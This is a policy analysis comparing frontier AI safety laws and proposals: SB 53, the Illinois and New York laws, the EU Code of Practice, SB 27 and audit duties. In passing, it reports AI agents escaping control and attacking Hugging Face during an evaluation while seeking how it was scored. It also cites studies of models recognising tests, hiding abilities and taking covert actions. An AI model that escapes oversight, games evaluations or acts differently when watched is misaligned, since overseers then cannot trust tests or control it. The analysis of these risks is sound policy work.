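Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making the company the main target of regulation. For example, the rules could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Its duties would apply to its activities as a whole, regardless of the size of any one model.

They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators without technical training can more easily keep a spending threshold up to date. They also argue that some dangers do not come from the properties of a single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret from a developer and use it to build a powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for dangerous behaviour. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons might become dangerous when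 combined with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

Some proponents of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare developers with banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can assess each drug separately. A sound financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

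The trigger in the sample text still depends on technical definitions. It covers research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Companies could argue about whether a project meets that description, just as they could argue about how to count operations.

A more serious objection is that a cheap model can be dangerous too. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he was concerned that it did not protect against risk from small developers. SB 53 addressed this by requiring transparency reports from all frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. That covers small companies with large models, but neither this requirement nor a $1 billion spending test would cover a small company that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars.

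The argument about secrets, sabotage and combinations of models is the strongest part of the proposal, but it is more about what the duties should be than about what should trigger them. A law can use compute to identify a developer and then regulate its security and internal controls, a combination Ball and Ramakrishnan find promising. SB 53 already moves in that direction, since most of its requirements apply only when both the model and the company exceed their thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Ball has since joined OpenAI, which any of these tests would cover.

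### Open-weight and foreign developers

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act exempts such models. Both count making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deploying it. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that had sold access to a model might have to publish a new transparency report before releasing its weights. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

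The rules are less clear about someone who modifies an open model. Suppose a small firm downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it to summarise medical records. The Illinois definition adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that the firm has trained a frontier model and is a frontier developer, or that only its own computing counts and it has no duties. The second reading seems more sensible, but the text does not rule out the first. Under the first reading, the firm would have only the basic duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

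Foreign developers have no general exemption either. The Illinois registration duty applies even to a company that operates only partly in the state, wherever it is headquartered. However, the Illinois definition of a person covers only nongovernmental bodies, so the law appears to exclude a foreign government's laboratory. New York's law applies to models developed or operated in the state and exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market.

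The FRONTIER Act would cover entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but it would count AI spending only if a company incurred it in that commerce. A Chinese developer that paid Chinese engineers and used Chinese data centres could argue that most of its budget did not count. It might then stay below the $1 billion threshold while offering its model to Americans.

### Who may change the thresholds

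Several people who study these thresholds expect them to go out of date. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy described fixed thresholds as both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Yet California legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. Illinois will have a similar arrangement from 2029, with its emergency management agency making the recommendations.

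The European Commission can amend the EU thresholds itself, and the AI Act expressly mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising the compute threshold helps when computing becomes cheap and too many ordinary models cross it. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing, the threshold needs to come down, and only Congress could lower it.

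Maldonado proposes that CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would directly cover small, efficient models that have those capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if legal duties depended on finding a dangerous capability, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's old scaling policy created much the same incentive. A compute threshold is cruder, but a company cannot avoid it by declining to test its model.

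## What developers must write down and publish

Most of a large frontier developer's duties under the state laws concern documents. It must write a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and keep certain records. The California Legislature established these duties in SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied most of the wording.

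### The safety framework

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Four concern the risk itself: the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, its review before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and the dangers of internal use, including a model that evades oversight. The other six are outside assessment, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and updates to the framework.

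A company can describe its approach without giving much detail. It must explain how it sets its danger thresholds, but it may set them wherever it likes. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, is slightly more demanding because, as introduced, it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. Illinois kept California's wording.

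Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test each new model for two weeks before release, but releases one after a week of testing because a rival is about to launch. If the developer also tells the public that it followed its framework, it has committed two violations, because the false statement counts separately from the broken promise. To release early legally, it would have to change the framework first.

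SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year but lets it revise the framework at any time. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, which the law doesn't require to be sound. Read literally, the law would let a developer cut testing from two weeks to one, release the model the next day and tell the public nearly a month later. A court might hold that the published framework binds the developer until it publishes a new one, but the statute leaves this open.

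The ban on false statements covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models or about how the company manages that risk, and its wording doesn't limit it to the framework or other official documents. It also binds small frontier developers, although the penalty clauses in all three state laws name only large ones. Statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so being honest but careless is not a defence. The exemption doesn't apply to the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that skipped a safeguard because it misread its own framework in good faith would still have broken the law.

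California's Attorney General can also challenge safety claims under older laws. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. SB 53 may still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws.

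### Vague promises

SB 53 depends on companies' own commitments, but it creates a bad incentive by exposing companies that make more precise commitments to more legal risk. A promise of two weeks of testing by outside biologists is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing, informed by expert input."

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities in models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the model's safety report, which described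 narrower conditions for the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote the rule and then published its own interpretation of it alongside the disputed release. If courts accept such interpretations, unclear rules will protect the developers that wrote them. But courts may reject them, because they often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

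*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that when every company's framework has the same gap, the cause may be that nobody has yet developed a good method. Vague wording is therefore not always evasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks typically contain no numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A law can't get reliable risk figures from developers if nobody knows how to calculate them.

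Lawmakers can still require more specific contents. SB 53 requires companies to address all ten subjects it lists. Because the penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, the Attorney General could also argue that a framework which merely names a subject does not describe the company's approach to it. But SB 53 gives no California agency the power to prescribe a framework's contents. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues include the level of detail among the choices California must make early in implementation. New York's new office has more scope because it can write rules to implement the act and consider further publication duties.

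The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements for what these documents must contain. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code generally divides each serious risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. A regulator can use these details to compare the company's forecast with what happened. The company chooses the tiers but must justify them.

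Having an outsider judge whether a company's framework is adequate would address the weakness most directly, but none of the three state laws requires this. The Code requires companies to assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it, but they do this themselves.

### Unannounced changes

Companies revise these documents often, and their explanations leave out a lot. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. For these changes, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

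In their published accounts of revisions, companies did not explain what had happened to the commitment in 64% of material changes. In about half of these cases, the company mentioned only the commitment or its general type. Companies did not mention the other half at all, which made up 30% of all material changes. These figures exclude revisions for which a company published no account, including all four of xAI's.

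Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The direction of these results is more convincing than the exact percentages. A Claude AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and no second person coded them independently. The coding rules counted a revision as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, which raises the share of weakenings. The collection includes versions from before SB 53 took effect, so the 64% figure does not measure how often developers broke the law.

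SB 53 requires a company to justify a modification to its framework, but not to list what it changed. A company could truthfully say that it had "updated the framework to reflect experience" without disclosing that it had removed a promise, and readers would have to find the omission themselves. The EU Code is somewhat stricter. It requires a changelog that describes how and why the company updated the framework, with a version number and date.

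Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change. A marked-up copy showing all added and deleted text would give readers much of the same information, and software can produce one in seconds. Anthropic has published such copies for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. For the revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries fully identified only three. However, a marked-up copy doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones, such as a corrected comma.

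SB 53 requires a developer to publish its modified framework but not to keep earlier versions online. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

### The transparency report

Even small frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers the model's dangers, so a start-up below the revenue threshold could release a model that helps people make nerve agents without mentioning this in its report, as long as it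 said nothing misleading about the risk.

Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish with a model. They don't have to publish the assessments themselves. Legislators removed a requirement to disclose testing when they narrowed the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

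Companies update their models frequently, and SB 53 again lets the developer decide which updates are substantial enough to require a new report. The developer's framework must describe how it makes that decision. A company that sets a high threshold could improve a model many times without publishing a new report.

New York requires the same contents. Illinois adds that large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare claims across models. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the engrossed text gives no separate date for transparency reports. The reporting duty therefore seems to start a year before a large developer must have the framework its report is supposed to describe.

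The EU Code requires a much fuller document, the Model Report, which goes to the European Commission's AI Office.

| | SB 53 transparency report, large developers | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Test results | Summary | All results relevant to the risks, with the methods, scoring and comparisons with human performance where applicable |
| Reasons for release | Not required | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions that would undermine it |
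| Outside evaluators | How far they took part | Their available reports, or a justification for using none |
| Future plans | Not required | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |
| Updates | With each substantially modified version | When something undermines the case for release, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples are useful because a score alone does not show why a model got it. If a model scores 20% on a test of laboratory skills, a specialist who reads some of the answers may be able to tell whether it lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or lost marks for putting its answers in the wrong format.

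The company must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. A developer may also decline to sign the Code and show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

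Research on model cards, which are less regulated, suggests that developers will not provide detail without pressure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards that developers publish with open-weight models. The safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer had tested the model, what failures had been observed or which attacks weakened its safeguards. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough its documentation was, and which developer made it mattered more.

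The study found no sign that widely used models are better documented, so it gives no reason to hope that users will push companies to improve. Some of its results rest on counts of safety keywords, which show that a card mentions a subject but not how well it covers it. SB 53 would also apply only to the open models above its computing threshold. Still, a large developer could meet the duty to "summarize" with a few sentences not much more informative than these cards, because the statute sets no standard for reporting tests.

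### Summaries of risk from internal use

Under SB 53, a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it, so it does not have to publish a transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risk from internal use, every three months by default. They may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois they need the state's agreement to do so.

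The duty covers "any assessment" of internal risk that a company has made, so a company that has made none arguably has nothing to send. The framework duty partly closes this gap, since a company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risk and then follow what it wrote. But the company still decides how often and how thoroughly the framework requires it to make those assessments.

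The public doesn't see these summaries. California exempts them from its public records law and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The annual public report that the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce from 2027 covers critical safety incidents, not internal use. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports with other parts of government, but those provisions don't mention internal-use summaries. New York's amending bill expressly lets the state's new office share the summaries with other government bodies.

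Secrecy is a problem here because the most serious known failure began in internal use. According to the California Attorney General, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, without the safeguards built into its public releases. SB 53 had been in force for half a year by then, but only a small group of officials would know whether OpenAI had warned the state about such a risk in one of its summaries.

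California requires more than the EU Code does for models that never leave the company. The Code's signatories must manage risks throughout a model's life, but they must send the AI Office a Model Report only when they place the model on the market.

### Redaction

A developer may redact parts of a document it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe in the published version the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow. It must keep the removed information for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

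Developers are plainly right to keep some test details secret. If a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent, a complete account would include the questions that worked and the model's answers. But if the developer publishes only the conclusion that the model "provided no significant help", an independent chemist has nothing to check. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the number of questions, the score and the comparison with human experts, and to withhold the questions. SB 53 permits this but doesn't require it.

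No official approves redactions in advance, and SB 53 does not automatically entitle the state to a full copy. An official who suspected that a company was citing cybersecurity to hide bad results would have to seek the original through an investigation or a lawsuit. In Illinois, the independent auditor will have access to every unredacted document, under precautions such as reading on the premises and limits on taking notes. However, the company may redact the auditor's report before state officials see it, so a private auditor could know more about a developer's safety measures than the Illinois Attorney General.

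Under the EU Code, companies disclose more to the regulator than to the public. They give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it. They also give it a Model Report, which they may redact only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries of both documents only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

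This arrangement suits information that is dangerous to publish, but it depends on the AI Office having enough experts to read the reports closely. When the Code was published in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Under the Californian approach, independent researchers can find mistakes that officials miss, as the Midas Project tried to do, but they can check only what the company leaves visible.

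### Retained records

Apart from the five-year rule for redacted material, SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep records such as test logs, drafts of risk assessments or notes on the decision to release a model. Illinois adds only a requirement that developers keep the full audit report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

Companies that sign the EU Code keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release. They must also record the main decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show the AI Office on request how they followed the Code. In California, a developer can delete test logs without violating SB 53 unless its own framework promised to keep them, so someone investigating a three-year-old release might find that the logs are gone.

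## Safety evaluations and approval before training or release

Under SB 53, a large developer must carry out whatever testing its own framework describes. A law that required testing directly would have to specify what SB 53 leaves to the company: which dangers the tests cover, which version of the model the testers get, how hard they try to draw out its abilities, when the testing takes place, and what the company must do after a bad result.

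### What a duty to evaluate must specify

The EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other serious risks their model might pose. California's AB 1 would require assessment for catastrophic risk and would extend that term to recursive self-improvement. A closed list of risks is easier to enforce but can miss an unexpected ability.

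Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so testers who see only refusals learn something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole the weights. A thorough testing requirement would therefore cover both a version with few or no safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and the version customers will use, to measure how well the safeguards work.

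Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities. A model may do much better with software tools, more computing time or repeated attempts, and a determined criminal would use all of these. A developer that wanted a low score could get one without lying, by giving the model no tools and running each task once.

Before training there is no model to test, so a developer can only forecast from smaller models and prepare safeguards. Tests just before release are more informative, but they come too late for dangers that arise inside the company before then. Unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result, a duty to test requires little more than keeping records.

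### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer systems. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 100 expert-level tasks. The version meant for customers refuses nearly all of the tasks. A version without safeguards completes seven on the first attempt, far below the threshold.

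An attacker can try more than once, though. If the model had an independent 7% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, which would put it above the threshold. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so ten attempts would usually raise the score by less. The developer will choose the number of attempts unless the law specifies it.

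The developer now adds monitoring and limits access to vetted customers. It then hires outside experts to attack these safeguards, and they get through on the third day. What happens next depends on the law:

- Under SB 53, the company may release the model unless its own framework requires the safeguards to hold out longer.
- Under the EU Code, it may go ahead only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, by criteria that it wrote itself.
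- Under AB 1, state-assigned evaluators would be working inside the company if it were large enough. California's Office of Emergency Services could also issue an emergency order suspending the model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek.
- Under a system of prior approval, the company would have to wait for someone else's permission.

### The EU Code and AB 1 compared

The EU Code goes into far more detail about the quality of testing. Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and must guard against the model hiding its abilities. They give testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations. Signatories must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market. During development, they run lighter tests at points they choose,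 such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

AB 1 would require an assessment before internal use as well as before release, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The assessment before internal use is the bill's main advantage over the Code, because the Hugging Face attack began with models OpenAI was using internally. Newsweek reports that developers would also have to address severe threats, not just assess them.

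It may be hard to say when internal use begins, because engineers can use a half-trained model to write code while training continues, and testing a model is itself a use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. A law that requires tests before internal use therefore also needs to require secure testing conditions.

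### Government testing bodies

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works by agreement with developers and has had arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reports.

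The public sees little of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models by agreement but has published more of its overall findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers tests of more than 30 systems. The institute's experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time the experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours, a large improvement but still a short time for a determined group.

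Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to create a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together.

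Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. The order's testing provisions concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, do the technical assessment while agencies keep the final decision. This would keep the tests secret, which is reasonable when they measure hacking skills, but secrecy about the procedure itself seems harder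 to justify. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

### How far test results can be trusted

Legal testing requirements and government testers both depend on tests that work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended outside evaluation but acknowledged "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

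Safety testing before release is difficult partly because a limited number of tests can't rule out rare failures. Suppose testers put a model in 1,000 situations and it never misbehaves. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. If customers put the model in similar situations a million times a day, it could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. Testers would need a million clean results to lower that limit to three a day.

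The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell the difference by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

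Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

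These experiments used older models, and the problem has probably grown since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

A model's successes on tests are more reliable evidence of its abilities than its failures. A model that completes a hacking task can do that task, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have held back, or may not have been tested hard enough. Even success is limited evidence, since a model can pass a biology exam without being much help in a laboratory. It is still safer for a law to require safeguards after a high score than to remove them after a low one.

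### Two meanings of "pre-approved safety audit"

A "pre-approved safety audit" can mean an audit that a company must pass before it proceeds with its work. It can also mean an audit by a body that the government has approved in advance, during which the company may continue its work. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses approved bodies in the second way.

Drug regulation is the best-known example of requiring companies to wait for a regulator's review. A US company with a promising drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it on people. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, trials can begin. They usually run in three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to as many as several thousand patients. The company then applies to sell the drug, and this time it needs the FDA's explicit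 approval, which requires a finding that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The agency aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months for a priority application.

The two stages have opposite defaults, and a law on AI could use either. It could let a model go ahead after a fixed period unless an official objected, or make it wait until an official agreed. The analogy is weaker in other respects. The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its harms in patients with a particular disease because the drug has a stated use. A general-purpose model has no such defined use, and no established method of testing it compares with a clinical trial.

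### Early licensing proposals

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither proposal.

California's SB 1047 came closer, though it never gave the state the power to approve models. An early text from the California Legislature would have required developers to determine, before training began, whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. A later version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required a governance programme before training and a risk assessment, subject to outside audit, before use or release. It would also have created a state Division of Frontier Models to oversee the process.

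Federal policy has since moved towards testing, but not towards licensing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted earlier reports that new models might need pre-clearance, but the June order states that its testing provisions do not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still create such a requirement, but the draft Great American AI Act would not. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* explains that the draft relies on private audits after training, twice a year for large developers, and that no agency could veto a release.

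The government can stop a model without a licensing law. Ten days after the order, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reports that officials used export controls and cited national security. They gave the company no specific reasons, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

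The case complicates the choice between licensing developers and leaving them alone. Even without a licensing law, a company may face a government veto, possibly with no published standard to meet beforehand and no stated reasons to answer afterwards. A licensing law could at least provide the standard and the reasons.

### SB 27's limits on AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would restrict how fast the largest developers can use AI to build better AI. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, describe two main restrictions, both starting on 1 April 2027:

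- A cap on the share of a developer's computing that may go to frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A waiting period after each change to a model's weights. During this time the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not use it to automate its own frontier AI research.

The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum share of their computing on safety.

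Neither restriction is prior approval in the FDA's sense. The waiting period gives a company time to test a new model before relying on it, but the company may then proceed whatever the tests found. The cap doesn't depend on test results. Both are therefore easier to administer than a licence, and useful even if nobody can measure danger well, but a harmless model waits as long as a dangerous one.

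A company could also meet a cap on research's share of its computing by adding computing for customers instead of cutting research. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and uses 70 for research and 30 for customers. A 50% cap would force it to cut research to 50 units, but if it added 40 units for customers, its total would be 140 and it could keep all 70 for research. The cap would therefore slow a company with few customers more than one with a large business, unless the regulator also set an absolute limit. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of the bill but is worried about fractional caps.

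Independent verification of developers' reports on how they allocate computing would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and developers could choose how to measure their own computing. Lifland and colleagues criticise both provisions. They expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, so on that forecast compliance would go unverified during the period they most want the bill to cover.

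### Arguments about prior approval

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, defenders can't use it while it is under review. Developers also lose income, especially when a rival may overtake the model within months. This concern may have influenced the executive order, since an earlier draft called for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware, and the final version called for 30.

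A regulator can reduce the harm from delay by setting a fixed deadline, or by letting trusted users start early, as the order does for operators of critical infrastructure. But if a model can go ahead automatically after the deadline, the review protects nobody when the agency has too few staff to finish it. Supporters of SB 27 see delay as useful. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill would provide about a year for safety research and for wider agreements.

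Regulators may also lack the expertise to decide well. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order relies on existing funds and leaves it unclear which organisations will do some of the technical work. Money would help, and the Great American AI Act draft would give $100 million a year to CAISI, which already has experience with unreleased models. However, money will not quickly produce reliable tests. With weak tests, an agency would either refuse models it could not prove safe or approve them on little evidence, and commercial pressure would push it towards approval.

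Official approval might create false confidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models. An approved model can also change after release, as users connect it to new tools or find ways around its safeguards. Drug regulators address a similar problem by monitoring drugs after approval and withdrawing some of them. An AI regulator could similarly make approval temporary. Companies' own safety reports may already make the public overconfident, so an imperfect official check should be compared with whatever checks companies choose for themselves.

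The hardest objection to answer is that American approval rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers kept training. The United States could require approval for any model sold there, including foreign ones, just as the FDA's rules apply to imported drugs. That would protect American companies from unfair competition at home, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government from using its own models or Americans from downloading open weights.

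How much a delay matters depends on its length and the size of the country's lead. Thirty days would matter little to a country that was a year ahead and a good deal to one that was two months ahead. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 27, replies that the United States will not win the race by building systems it can neither understand nor control. His answer is good if the main danger comes from a developer's own models. If the main danger is a hostile state getting ahead, limits on American developers would need matching limits abroad, and California cannot make treaties.

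## What a safety audit checks, and how

An audit avoids the delay of prior approval, but how much an auditor can find depends on the question they have to answer and what the company must let them see.

### How an audit duty became law

Audit clauses failed in two states before Illinois enacted one. The California Assembly's *SB 1047* describes 2024 committee amendments that would have required third-party audits from 2028, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The veto is weak evidence that audits were the obstacle, because the bill also imposed much heavier duties, such as being able to shut a model down. California's SB 53 and New York's bill each lost a similar clause before the final text. New York's clause was dropped after fierce opposition, which is stronger evidence that audits were the obstacle.

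Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the law's yearly audit as a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI had endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's support probably made the bill easier to pass, though it did not necessarily extend to the audit.

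### The Illinois procedure

The audit clause in the enrolled law, which the Illinois General Assembly published as Public Act 104-0538, matches the engrossed text word for word.

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Standards for auditing frontier AI are still at an early stage, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what an audit involves. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine.

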